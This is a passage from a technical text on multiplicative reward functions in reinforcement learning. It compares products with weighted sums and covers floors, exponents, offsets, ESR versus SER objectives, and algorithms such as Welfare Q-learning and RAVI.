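The number c acts as an exponent, because exp(−c·p) is exp(−p) raised to the power c. An exponential also preserves order, so at a single step this product ranks outcomes exactly as a weighted sum of the penalties would. One unit of the first penalty is always worth c1/c2 units of the second, however large either has become. The product and the weighted sum can still lead to different behaviour once the agent adds rewards over time.

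*Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* (2023) uses another conversion for penalties on jerky control. It converts a penalty L into the score w/(w + L), which is one half when L equals the threshold w and declines slowly as L increases further.

The choice of conversion matters more than it appears to. Suppose two penalties add up to 0.8, and the robot can either take all of it on one penalty or split it evenly:

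| Score for a penalty p | Product for penalties of 0.8 and 0 | Product for penalties of 0.4 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p, clipped | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| exp(−p) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| exp(−p²) | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 1/(1 + p) | 0.56 | 0.51 |

With the straight line, the product favours the even split, and with the plain exponential it favours neither. Imitation rewards favour balance because they square the errors before applying the exponential. With 1/(1 + p), the product is higher for one large penalty than for two moderate ones with the same total, because each further unit of penalty removes a smaller share of the score than the one before. A designer who chose a product to keep the robot from neglecting one objective could lose that benefit when converting penalties to scores.

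### Exponents as weights

Putting a 5 in front of the uprightness term makes it matter more in a weighted sum, but in a product it scales every reward by the same factor and leaves the trade-offs unchanged. The larger rewards may still cause problems for an algorithm whose settings suit smaller ones. The 5 also changes the trade-offs if the designer adds other terms outside the product or clips the scaled uprightness term at 1.

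Raising a term to a higher power changes the trade-offs. Squaring leaves 0 and 1 where they are and lowers everything in between, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.5 becomes 0.25. A 1% drop in the original term then lowers the reward by about 2%. *Adapt On-the-Go* squares its uprightness term, and El Mabsout and colleagues square the angle score in a task where the agent balances a pendulum. They report that without the square the pendulum would still end upright, but the agent would learn more slowly. That is plausible for a task where a well-trained agent can satisfy both objectives. When the objectives conflict, the exponents also determine which compromise the agent learns.

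To choose exponents, a designer can ask which proportional changes would cancel out. If the robot's owner would accept half the energy-saving score in return for a 25% higher speed score, then 1.25^a must equal 2^b, where a is the exponent on speed and b is the exponent on energy saving. This makes a about 3.1 times b, so if the exponents add to 1, a is about 0.76 and b is about 0.24. The question is worth repeating at a different starting point, because no pair of exponents will fit if the owner gives a very different answer when the battery is nearly empty.

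Nested geometric means also set exponents. Mysore and colleagues take the geometric mean of the four motors' smoothness scores, do the same for the four thrust scores, and then take the geometric mean of those two results and the tracking score. This gives tracking an exponent of 1/3 and each motor's smoothness an exponent of 1/12. If they had put all nine scores into one geometric mean, tracking would have had an exponent of only 1/9, and the reward would have depended much less on how well the drone followed the pilot's commands.

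### Where zero lies

Adding a positive constant to a term in a product means that a zero score on that term lowers the reward but no longer makes it zero. Suppose a robot scores 1 for speed and 0 for saving energy, so the geometric mean is 0. If the designer adds 0.1 to the energy-saving score and divides by 1.1 to keep its maximum at 1, the geometric mean rises to 0.30.

Economists have a version that moves the zero the other way. The Stone–Geary function, named after Richard Stone and Roy Geary, subtracts a subsistence level from each good before multiplying:

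U = (x − s)^a × (y − t)^b

where s and t are the minimum amounts a person needs. With both set to zero, it is the ordinary Cobb–Douglas function. A robot that needs 20% of its battery to get home could have a battery term of (charge − 0.2)/0.8, clipped at zero. At 25% charge the term is about 0.06 instead of 0.25. Using another 5% of the battery would cut the unshifted term by a fifth, but it takes the shifted term to zero.

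The 300 degrees per second in the drone's tracking score also sets a zero point. With β as this limit, the score for an error e is 1 − e/β, or (β − e)/β. Dividing by β only rescales the score, so for errors below β, the limit affects the trade-offs only by setting where the score reaches zero. At an error of 30 degrees per second, one more degree per second lowers the tracking score by 0.4% if β is 300 and by 1.4% if β is 100. Reducing β from 300 to 100 therefore makes tracking more than three times as important at that error, with no change to any exponent. Mysore and colleagues recognise that their product is sensitive to such shifts and suggest using them to make some terms more important than others.

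El Mabsout and colleagues make this a formal part of their language for robot objectives. Their "priority offset" replaces a score f with (f + δ)/(1 + δ), where δ is positive. In a task where a spacecraft lands on a pad, being near the pad has no offset, leg contact has an offset of 0.1 and saving fuel has an offset of 0.5. With a geometric mean over their five terms, a craft that is otherwise perfect but gets 0 for fuel keeps 80% of the full score. It keeps 62% if the 0 is for leg contact and nothing if the 0 is for being near the pad.

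An offset and an exponent therefore express different kinds of importance. A small exponent makes a term matter little throughout its range, but a zero in that term still makes the whole reward zero. An offset limits how much a failure on one term can reduce the reward. Designers who think of some objectives as essential and others as desirable probably want offsets on the desirable ones.

### The floor and the root

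Mysore and colleagues combine their K terms with

R = [min(1, r1 + ε) × min(1, r2 + ε) × … × min(1, rK + ε)]^(1/K)

where ε is a small positive floor. The floor keeps a single zero from hiding how well the agent did on everything else. The K-th root keeps the result on the scale of the terms. Without it, ten terms at a respectable 0.8 would multiply to about 0.11. The cap at 1 keeps the floor from pushing a good score above the maximum, so with a floor of 0.01 every score from 0.99 upwards counts as perfect.

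If the agent fails completely on one term and is perfect on the rest, the formula gives ε^(1/K). With ε = 0.01, the results are:

| Number of terms | Reward left by the floor-and-root formula | Reward left by an equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 22% | 67% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% |
| 10 | 63% | 90% |
| 20 | 79% | 95% |

One failed term leaves the agent with 10% of the reward when there are two terms, but almost two thirds when there are ten, so describing this formula as a logical "and" is misleading for long lists. With ten terms, the floor would have to be 10⁻¹⁰ for one failure to reduce the reward to 10%.

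Unlike the root, the floor changes how the formula ranks finished outcomes. With ten terms and a floor of 0.01, an outcome that fails completely on one term and is perfect on the other nine ties with an outcome that is perfect on one and scores about 0.6 on the other nine. An agent would therefore fail one objective completely if doing so raised the other nine from below about 0.6 to perfect. If that objective is to avoid hitting people, the designer needs a lower floor for it or a hard limit.

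A product can also stay above zero without an added floor. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) scores a language model's reasoning steps by multiplying factors of the form 1 − λ·r, where r is the share of steps with a particular fault and λ is below 1. With λ = 0.4, the factor is still 0.6 when every step has the fault. The designer chooses a separate λ for each fault, so each factor has its own minimum, and adding more factors doesn't weaken the existing ones.

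A product of many small terms can also be too small for a computer to store. In the single-precision numbers common in machine learning, 23 terms at 0.01 multiply to exactly zero. *logLTN* (2023), on training neural networks with fuzzy logic, describes the usual remedy, which is to add the logarithms of the terms. To get the floor-and-root reward, the program divides that sum by K and then takes the exponential. It should not use the logarithm itself as the reward, because the logarithm of any score below 1 is negative, which would bring back the incentive to end episodes early.

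### How much a small improvement earns

The derivative of the reward with respect to a term gives the extra reward for a small improvement in that term. In a weighted sum it is the weight w_i, whatever the other terms are doing. For the Cobb–Douglas product R it is

∂R/∂r_i = a_i · R / r_i

Most reinforcement learning algorithms don't calculate this derivative. They try different actions, compare the returns and shift the policy towards whatever did better. But the derivative still determines how much a small difference in one term changes the reward. If it is close to zero, random variation between attempts will hide the difference. Algorithms that multiply estimated values instead of rewards, such as those in *Sim-Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation* and in the work of El Mabsout and colleagues, use the derivative directly when they update the policy.

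The plain product x·y gives a weak learning signal when both terms are low. Its derivative with respect to x is y, so the lower the agent scores on y, the less it gains by improving x. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), which examines formulas for "and" and "or" in neural network training, calls this "not a sensible learning strategy", because the signal is weakest when the agent has most to learn. If both scores are 0.05, raising x by 0.01 adds 0.0005 to the product, compared with 0.005 to the equally weighted sum (x + y)/2.

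The geometric mean avoids this weakness because its derivative with respect to x, 0.5·√(y/x), depends only on the ratio of the two terms. When both terms are 0.05, the derivative is 0.5, the same as for the equally weighted sum. The K-th root therefore helps with learning as well as with scale.

It also creates a steep slope near zero. With an exponent below 1, the derivative grows without bound as one term approaches zero while the others stay above zero. If y is 1, the derivative of the geometric mean with respect to x is 5 when x is 0.01 and 50 when x is 0.0001. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) finds the same behaviour in power means with p below 1 and warns that such gradients can make training unstable. In a reward, the steepness directs effort to the worst term, which is the point of using a product, but it also magnifies noise. A sensor error that moves a score from 0 to 0.01 moves the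 geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. With a floor of 0.01 on x, the slope in this example can't exceed 5.

*sLTN* (2026), a software framework for combining logic with neural networks, lets users choose their own formula for "and" because each formula produces different gradients. A product is still easier to learn from than a minimum, which passes a gradient only to the lowest term.

### Plateaus early in training

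The derivative of the product with respect to one term is zero when any other term is exactly zero. An untrained robot that falls over at once has an uprightness score of 0, so it gets no reward for moving its legs in a more useful way. It is on a plateau, where small changes in behaviour don't change the reward. The risk of this grows with the number of terms. If an untrained agent has a one in ten chance of scoring above zero on each of five terms, and the chances are independent, the product is above zero on one step in 100,000, while the sum is above zero on 41% of steps. A similar problem arises in language model training when every answer sampled for a question scores zero.

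Mysore and colleagues report a case that looks like a plateau. They trained Ant, a simulated four-legged creature, with the widely used algorithm soft actor-critic. The reward was a product of scores for progress, electricity use, joint positions and staying up. The agents got stuck early and never recovered. The same algorithm also failed when its only reward was the rescaled progress score, so Mysore and colleagues conclude that the product didn't cause the failure. Their test suggests that the progress score carried too little information after rescaling. Such a term is especially harmful in a product, because a low score on it reduces the reward for doing well on the others.

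A floor lets the agent earn reward for improving one term while another is at zero. Suppose speed is at 0.5 and uprightness at 0, with equal exponents. Without a floor, raising speed by 0.1 adds nothing to the geometric mean. With a floor of 0.01, it adds about 0.007, while raising uprightness by 0.1 adds about 0.17. The equally weighted sum adds 0.05 in either case. The floor therefore gives the robot some reward for speed but far more for staying upright. The designer has to choose how high to set it, because a higher floor strengthens the signal for speed but lets the robot score better while fallen.

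Graded terms help more because they address the cause of the zeros. For example, a score based on how far a robot's body tilts gives the agent information about how to fall less, while a term that is 1 if the robot is standing and 0 if it has fallen gives none. The score's range has to be wide enough to include an untrained agent's behaviour. If a new drone controller typically produces errors of 500 degrees per second, a score that reaches 0 at 300 is usually 0 and helps no more than a binary term. Exponential scores avoid exact zeros, but exp(−10) is about 0.00005, and a reward that small is effectively flat.

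### Starting with fewer terms

Freitag and colleagues instead leave some terms out at first. In the first stage of their curriculum, the agent learns only from a base reward for the task, r_b. In the second, it learns from the full reward, r_b + w·r_c, where r_c covers constraints such as using small motor commands and w is a weight. Training switches stages automatically once the value estimates for the policy's chosen actions have been high enough for a set number of steps. The agent stores both rewards with each experience, so it can reuse first-stage experience in the second stage.

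Freitag and colleagues compared this curriculum with training on the full reward from the start, in a standard set of simulated control tasks and a navigation task for a wheeled robot. The curriculum helped more as the weight on the constraints increased. In tasks such as spinning an object with a simulated finger, agents trained without it often learned only to keep their motor commands small. The curriculum made less difference when the task was easy even with constraints, or when the agent couldn't learn the task at all. Deleting the stored experiences between stages barely changed the results, so most of the benefit came from starting the second stage with a network already trained on the task.

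All these experiments used weighted sums, and the trap described is specific to sums, since a product with a speed term gives no reward for standing still. The experiments did not test whether the curriculum would help agents leave a product's plateau, but the idea is easy to adapt to products. Any positive number raised to the power 0 is 1, so a designer can switch a term off by setting its exponent to 0 and raise the exponent later. If the terms are stored separately, the program can recalculate old rewards with the new exponents.

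Priority offsets give a similar sequence without a switch. In the geometric mean of (f0 + δ) and f1, improving f1 earns more than improving f0 as long as f1 is below f0 + δ. With δ at 0.5 and both scores starting at 0, the agent gains more from improving f1 until f1 reaches 0.5, when improving either score earns the same if f0 is still 0. El Mabsout and colleagues point out that the reward function stays the same throughout, so the agent doesn't have to relearn its value estimates. They leave to future work a full analysis of how gradients pass through their formulas.

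### Shaping inside and outside the product

Designers can also guide an agent across a plateau with potential-based shaping. They give every state a number called its potential, for example the fraction of the yard the robot has crossed. At each step they add the change in potential to the reward:

R' = R + Ψ(s') − Ψ(s)

where s is the old state, s' is the new one and Ψ is the potential. The robot gets a small bonus for every step forward and pays it back if it retreats. Over an episode the changes cancel, leaving only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. If every episode ends at the same potential, all policies that start from the same place receive the same total, so the best policy stays the best. (With discounting, the added term is γ·Ψ(s') − Ψ(s).) A later version of the work by Berducci and colleagues, *HPRS* (2025), credits the general proof to Ng and colleagues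 in 1999.

The proof makes no assumption about how the designer calculated R, so it holds when R is a Cobb–Douglas product and the shaping term is added to that product. It fails if the designer adds the shaping term to one of the factors instead. Suppose the speed term becomes r1 + Ψ(s') − Ψ(s) and is multiplied by the energy-saving score r2. The robot walks gently from a spot with potential 0 to one with potential 1, with an energy-saving score of 0.9, then gallops back with a score of 0.2. The shaping terms are +1 and −1, which would cancel if they were added outside the product. Inside it, they contribute 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which the robot can collect on every round trip. The speed factor can also turn negative on the way back, which a Cobb–Douglas product doesn't allow.

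Berducci and colleagues put the product inside the potential instead. In their main example, a car has to complete a lap without hitting a wall and should also meet five comfort requirements, such as steering smoothly. The potential is

Ψ = S + S·T + S·T·(C1 + C2 + C3 + C4 + C5)

where S is 1 if the car is safe and 0 if it has hit a wall, T is the fraction of the lap completed, and C1 to C5 are comfort scores. Halfway round the track, a safe and perfectly comfortable car has a potential of 1 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4. Comfort counts for more as the lap progresses, and it counts for nothing after a crash. The base reward is just 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

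This arrangement keeps the guarantee because the potential depends only on the current state, however many terms it multiplies. But the guarantee also means that the base reward alone determines which policies are best. A jerky lap and a smooth one both earn a base reward of 1, so the comfort scores can steer the agent towards the smooth lap during training without making it the better policy. A designer who wants comfort to affect which policy is best has to include it in the base reward.

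## Multiplying at each step, over an episode or over averages

Unlike a weighted sum, a product gives different results depending on whether the designer multiplies the terms at every step, at the end of an episode or after averaging over many episodes.

For two terms, let P(x, y) = x^a·y^b. Let r1(t) and r2(t) be the terms at step t, and let G1 and G2 be their returns over one episode. Episodes differ because the environment or the policy is partly random, so E[…] stands for the average over many of them. The designer can multiply at three points:

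- The per-step product multiplies the terms at every step and adds up the results: E[P(r1(0), r2(0)) + P(r1(1), r2(1)) + …].
- The expected scalarised return (ESR) multiplies the two returns of each episode and averages the results: E[P(G1, G2)].
- The scalarised expected return (SER) averages each return over episodes and multiplies the averages: P(E[G1], E[G2]).

Vamplew and colleagues recommend ESR when the outcome of each episode matters and SER when only the average over many episodes does. ESR therefore suits a patient who goes through a treatment once, while SER may be enough for a warehouse whose manager looks only at yearly figures.

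### The same policies under each rule

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps, rewards are not discounted, and P is the geometric mean. Policy A alternates between earning (1, 0) and (0, 1). Policy B tosses a coin at the start of each episode and earns either (1, 0) at every step or (0, 1) at every step. Policy C earns (0.4, 0.4) at every step.

| Policy | Per-step product | ESR | SER | Equally weighted sum |
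|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (alternates) | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B (tosses one coin) | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C (steady) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The per-step product ranks C first because A and B have one term at zero on every step. ESR ranks A first because A's ten steps add up to (5, 5), while every episode of B ends at (10, 0) or (0, 10). Under SER, B does as well as A because its returns also average (5, 5) over many episodes. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a coin toss like B's to explain why they prefer ESR. Their reward terms belong to different people, and they don't want to call a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode.

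With the geometric mean, a policy's per-step score never exceeds its ESR score, and its ESR score never exceeds its SER score. The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function, such as the geometric mean, is at most the function of the average. An agent that earns 4 under the per-step product therefore has an ESR score of at least 4, but policy A shows that a high ESR score does not guarantee a high per-step score.

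The per-step product suits terms that have to be good at the same moment, such as a walking robot's speed and uprightness. A robot that sprints while falling and then stands still could have high episode totals for both without ever being fast and upright at once. ESR suits terms that can be satisfied at different times within an episode, such as deliveries to two neighbourhoods in one day.

A designer can also add the weighted logarithms of the terms at each step, R = a1·log r1 + a2·log r2. This is an ordinary weighted sum of logarithms, so it keeps the conveniences of a sum. But adding these rewards over time amounts to averaging geometrically over time as well as over objectives. A policy that alternates between (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) totals 5 under the per-step geometric mean and beats policy C. If the designer instead averages the logarithms over the ten steps and then undoes the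 logarithm, the alternating policy gets 0.3 and C gets 0.4. If any term is zero at even one step, the total is minus infinity. *An exact solution in Markov decision process with multiplicative rewards* (Yao and Sun, 2020) multiplies the rewards of successive steps instead of adding them, which is a product over time rather than over objectives.

### Covariance and risk

Policy B's scores differ between ESR and SER because its two returns move in opposite directions. For any two random quantities X and Y,

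E[X·Y] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance Cov(X, Y) is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. B's returns average 5 each, so the product of the averages is 25. One return is always 10 when the other is 0, which makes the covariance −25 and the average product 0. SER leaves out this covariance between episodes. The same identity applies to the steps within an episode: A's terms average 0.5 per step with a covariance of −0.25, so their product averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

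Taking the root or logarithm of a product changes the ranking of gambles but not of outcomes that are certain. Suppose one policy's episodes end at (9, 9) or (1, 1) with equal probability, and another's end at (9, 1) or (1, 9). For each gamble, the table shows the certain outcome whose score equals the gamble's average score over episodes.

| Score for an episode | (9, 9) or (1, 1) | (9, 1) or (1, 9) |
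|---|---|---|
| x + y | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| x·y | (6.4, 6.4) | (3, 3) |
| √(x·y) | (5, 5) | (3, 3) |
| log x + log y | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

The last three rules rank all certain outcomes in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. With x·y, an agent would prefer a gamble that averages (5, 5) to a certain (6, 6). With the logarithm, it would prefer a certain (4, 4) to the same gamble. When both returns rise and fall in proportion, the agent seeks risk if the exponents sum to more than 1 and avoids it if they sum to less than 1. The logarithm also removes the effect of covariance, because the average of log x + log y depends only on how each return varies by itself.

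Pitis (2023) states in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that any increasing transformation preserves the order of outcomes, but only one that just rescales and shifts always preserves how gambles rank by their average. An engineer who replaces a product with its logarithm to avoid very small numbers may therefore change what the agent learns.

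Decision analysts have worked out when a product is the right way to value gambles. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) starts from utility independence, which means that a person's choices among gambles on one objective don't depend on the level of the other. If this holds in both directions, and each objective has a utility u running from 0 to 1, then the overall utility is

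U = k1·u1 + k2·u2 + (1 − k1 − k2)·u1·u2

With k1 + k2 = 1 this is a weighted sum, and with k1 = k2 = 0 it is a pure product. A designer can find k1 by asking the robot's owner to compare a guaranteed outcome, top speed with no energy saved, with a gamble between perfection and complete failure. If the owner is indifferent when the chance of perfection is 30%, k1 is 0.3. A pure product is right only if the owner thinks the guaranteed outcome is no better than complete failure. Many owners probably think it is better, and a mixture of sum and product describes their preferences more accurately than either alone.

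### What a per-step reward can express

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise the return from a scalar Markov reward, which is a single number at each step that depends only on the current state and action. If the terms depend only on these, their product at each step is also a scalar Markov reward. A designer can therefore use it without changing the algorithm, which is much of its practical appeal.

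Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a scalar Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies based on the expected returns of several terms only if a weighted sum of those terms gives the same ranking. An SER product is a nonlinear function of the expected returns, so no scalar Markov reward reproduces its ranking except in degenerate cases, such as when one term has the same expected return under every policy.

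A second theorem in the same paper concerns a single return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, and two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. So no per-step reward can have a return equal to the square root or logarithm of another reward's return. There are exceptions in particular environments, such as those where each state can be reached by only one path, so that the state already records everything that has happened. Skalse and Abate object that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to exploit this, and that the resulting reward would stop working in a different environment.

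Both theorems concern the ranking of every policy or every sequence. If the designer only needs one policy to rank highest, a Markov reward can achieve this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter standard by arguing that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex task, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

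Their first theorem resembles one by the economist John Harsanyi, which Pitis also uses. Harsanyi assumed that the value of a gamble, under each objective and under their combination, is the average value of its outcomes. He also assumed that if two gambles have equal value under every objective, they have equal value under the combination. These assumptions imply that the combination is a weighted sum of the objectives.

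The ESR product breaks the second assumption. Policies A and B both give each objective an expected return of 5, but A has an ESR score of 5 and B has a score of 0. The SER product breaks the first assumption. Earning (1, 0) throughout or (0, 1) throughout scores 0, but choosing between them by coin toss scores 5. Anyone who thinks A is better than B has a reason to reject Harsanyi's conclusion if returns measure what each objective is worth. Alternatively, they could keep both assumptions by measuring worth with a nonlinear function of each return, such as its logarithm, and adding the results.

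Weighted sums have a related difficulty when objectives have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses each day between play, worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for one day and then working forever is worth 3.2, compared with 3 for working from the start, so the agent plays today and plans to work tomorrow. But it faces the same choice every day, so it never works, and playing forever is worth only 1.

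### Why value functions add but don't multiply

Since returns from a weighted sum add up, so do value functions. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a network to estimate a separate function Q_i for each reward term, meaning the expected return from that term after a given action in a given state. The overall value is then

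Q(s, a) = w1·Q1(s, a) + w2·Q2(s, a) + … + wK·QK(s, a)

and the agent uses this total to improve its policy. The designer can change the weights and re-evaluate the current policy without changing what the network has to predict.

The separate estimates also help the designer see why an agent acts as it does. MacGlashan and colleagues measured how much the direction of the policy update changed when they left out a term. In an episode with a simulated two-legged walker on difficult ground, the term for moving forward mostly had more influence than the penalty for falling. The penalty had more influence when the walker was about to fall into a pit, and again later when it got stuck. Their best version slightly outperformed soft actor-critic, the algorithm they had adapted, across eight simulated tasks, so keeping separate estimates didn't have to reduce performance.

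The value of a per-step product can't be computed from separate value functions for each term. Policy A and a policy that earns (0.5, 0.5) at every step both have a value of 5 for each term at the start of an episode, but their per-step geometric means sum to 0 for policy A and 5 for the other policy. No formula can give both totals from the same pair (5, 5), because the separate values don't show whether the terms were high at the same time.

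The designer can train one value function on the whole product, but it won't show how much each term contributes. MacGlashan and colleagues allow each component of a sum to be a nonlinear function of the state, so a product can be one component, but the contributions of its factors still can't be separated. Taking the logarithm of each term at each step keeps the breakdown, because the value functions of the logarithms add. In Fulfillment Priority Logic, El Mabsout and colleagues multiply the value estimates. This objective differs from the per-step product and is closer to SER.

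### What randomising does to the frontier

An agent can average the expected returns of two policies by tossing a coin to choose between them at the start of each episode. Changing the coin's bias gives every other point on the line between the two, so the set of expected returns is convex if the agent can randomise. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof, from earlier work on an algorithm called CAPQL, that the set is also convex for stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. When the set is convex, weighted sums can recover any Pareto-optimal point.

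This weakens the case for an SER product. Any expected returns that maximise the product also maximise some weighted sum. But the product is still scale-invariant, and the matching weighted sum may have other maxima, which is a problem if the agent settles on one of them.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give an example that shows both effects. A taxi with three time steps left can finish with three rides in neighbourhood A, one ride in each neighbourhood, or two rides in neighbourhood B. The outcomes are (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), and no weighted sum makes (1, 1) the best. Under ESR with the geometric mean, (1, 1) is best because the others score 0. Under SER, a coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 2) is better, since it averages (1.5, 1) and scores 1.22. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, that coin toss gets the highest possible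 weighted sum, 1.2, but always serving the same neighbourhood also gets 1.2, so the weighted sum doesn't favour mixing.

More generally, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that whether maximising a function of the returns gives a Pareto-optimal policy depends on both the function and the shape of the set of achievable returns. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) study piecewise-linear functions, such as one that sorts the returns and gives the largest weight to the lowest. They prove that the best policies for concave functions of this kind are also best for some weighted sum of the returns. Their proof doesn't cover the geometric mean, which isn't piecewise linear, but the convexity argument gives the same conclusion for SER if the agent can randomise.

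Randomising doesn't remove dents in the Pareto front under expected scalarised returns (ESR). Tossing a coin to choose between two episodes that each score 0 still gives an average of 0, so the difference between products and sums matters most when each episode is scored separately.

### Tracking totals within an episode

An agent maximising an ESR product has to account for what it has already earned. Peng and colleagues consider a choice between future returns of (1, 1) and (10, 0). The first has the higher product when the episode starts at (0, 0). If the agent has already earned (0, 10), the final totals would be (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second is better. A policy that depends only on the current state would have to make the same choice in both cases.

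Fan and colleagues show how much this can lower the expected geometric mean. In their example, one of n users, chosen at random, first receives a point. The agent then reaches the same state whoever received it, and must give a point to every user except one. If the agent remembers who already has a point, it can leave that user out, and everyone finishes with 1. If it sees only the current state, it guesses correctly with probability 1/n, and a wrong guess leaves someone with 0. The expected geometric mean is therefore 1 with memory and at most 1/n without it.

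Fan and colleagues also prove that the ESR problem is hard to solve even approximately. They start from the problem of dividing indivisible items among n users to get the highest geometric mean, which is known to be hard. They turn it into a reinforcement learning task in which the agent hands out one item per step and receives a reward equal to the item's worth to the recipient. The task has only as many states as items and nothing is random, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every such task. SER is easier because an agent that randomises can give each user a fraction of an item on average.

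Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, is a practical approximation. For every state and action, it stores each user's expected future return. The agent adds these to what each user has earned so far and picks the action with the highest geometric mean. This accounts for past rewards, but it uses only the average of each user's future return and so ignores the covariance between those returns. That may be why Siddique and colleagues describe the method as SER, although Fan and colleagues state an ESR objective.

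Fan and colleagues claim that the stored estimates always converge, though not necessarily to those of the best policy. They argue that each update brings any two tables of estimates closer together, but this seems to fail when two actions nearly tie. If one action's estimates are (4, 1) and another's are (1, 4), a tiny change in the estimates can switch which action is chosen, and each number used in the update then changes by 3.

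The experiments are more encouraging. In a grid world where a taxi serves several routes, Welfare Q-learning had the highest average geometric mean. Fan and colleagues searched for the weights that did best on that measure, but a weighted sum still had the lowest average, because no weights led the taxi to serve every route. In a second grid world, the agent collected gold, gems and swords. The weighted-sum agent mostly neglected swords, and when the researchers raised the reward for swords to 50, it collected them and ignored gems. The agent using the geometric mean kept roughly the same balance with either reward, as one would expect from the product's scale invariance.

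### An exact method and its cost

Peng and colleagues write down what the best policy must satisfy. Let c be the list of totals earned so far, t the number of steps left, and W the function that combines the totals, such as a geometric mean. Without discounting, the value of being in state s is

V(s, c, t) = max over actions a of E[V(s′, c + r(s, a), t − 1)], with V(s, c, 0) = W(c)

where s′ is the next state. This extends the Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that follow it. Once the state includes c and t, the task is an ordinary one again, with a reward of zero at every step until the agent receives W(c) at the end. The theorems of Skalse and Abate don't rule this out, because they concern rewards on the original states.

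Tracking the total for each term makes the set of states much larger. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds every total down to a multiple of α and fills in a table backwards from the last step. Its running time grows in proportion to (T/α)^d, where T is the number of steps and d is the number of terms. With 100 steps and α = 1, each state has about 10,000 possible combinations of totals for two terms and about 10 billion for five.

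RAVI comes within any chosen error ε of the best ESR score if the spacing is fine enough and small changes in the totals never cause large changes in W. The geometric mean meets this condition when the totals have an upper limit, but it is so steep near zero that the spacing must be very fine. If the other totals are at T, raising one total from 0 to δ changes the geometric mean by (T^(d−1)·δ)^(1/d), so keeping the change below ε requires δ < ε^d/T^(d−1). With five terms, halving ε therefore requires a spacing at least 32 times finer, which makes the table more than 30 million times larger.

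Peng and colleagues illustrate their guarantee with a smoother function, the sum of log(x + 1) over the totals. It has no steep slope at zero, but it can rank outcomes differently from the geometric mean. It scores (8, 0) at 2.2 and (2, 1) at 1.8, while the geometric mean gives them 0 and 1.4. In their experiments, they add 10⁻⁸ instead of 1, which stays close to the product but brings back the steep slope.

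They tested RAVI on a 15-by-15 grid where a taxi has 100 steps to serve two to five queues of passengers. The average geometric means were:

| Queues | RAVI | Best of the other methods | Equally weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 |

The other methods included Welfare Q-learning and policies that serve each queue in turn for a fixed time. The comparison with the weighted sum is weaker than Fan and colleagues' because Peng and colleagues didn't tune the weights. RAVI lost 3 of the 20 taxi comparisons, two when the score was the minimum and one when it was a power mean with p = 0.001. The last loss is odd because that power mean is almost identical to the geometric mean and never lower. With three queues, policies averaging 5.0 on the geometric mean would therefore average at least 5.0 on the power mean. RAVI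 reached only 3.3, so it must have failed to find much better policies.

In a second task, an agent gathers resources while avoiding enemies. Its score is R^0.4 × (1/(D + 1))^0.6, where R is the number of resources collected and D is the damage taken. This score is called "Cobb-Douglas", an economists' term rarely used in this literature. RAVI averaged 1.34, and the next best method, the weighted sum, averaged 0.87.

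These environments were deterministic, so the experiments don't test how well RAVI handles covariance or risk. RAVI also needs a model of the environment, although Peng and colleagues describe a version that learns one by exploring. The resources that version needs still grow exponentially with the number of terms. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds a similar dependence for Nash welfare, with upper and lower bounds on regret (the total shortfall from the best policy during learning) that both grow exponentially with the number of objectives. Part of this growth probably reflects scale, since a plain product of n returns as large as H can be as large as H^n.

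### Policy gradients for products of averages

SER products suit a different method, which adjusts the policy directly. Let J1 and J2 be the policy's expected returns. Skalse and Abate suggest following the gradient of a function of these returns, and for P(J1, J2) = J1^a·J2^b the chain rule gives

∇P = (a·P/J1)·∇J1 + (b·P/J2)·∇J2

where ∇ is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. At each update this is the gradient of a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the current returns. With the geometric mean and expected returns of (8, 2), the weights are 0.25 and 1, so a small gain in the second return counts four times as much as an equal gain in the first. As the returns change, the algorithm recalculates the weights.

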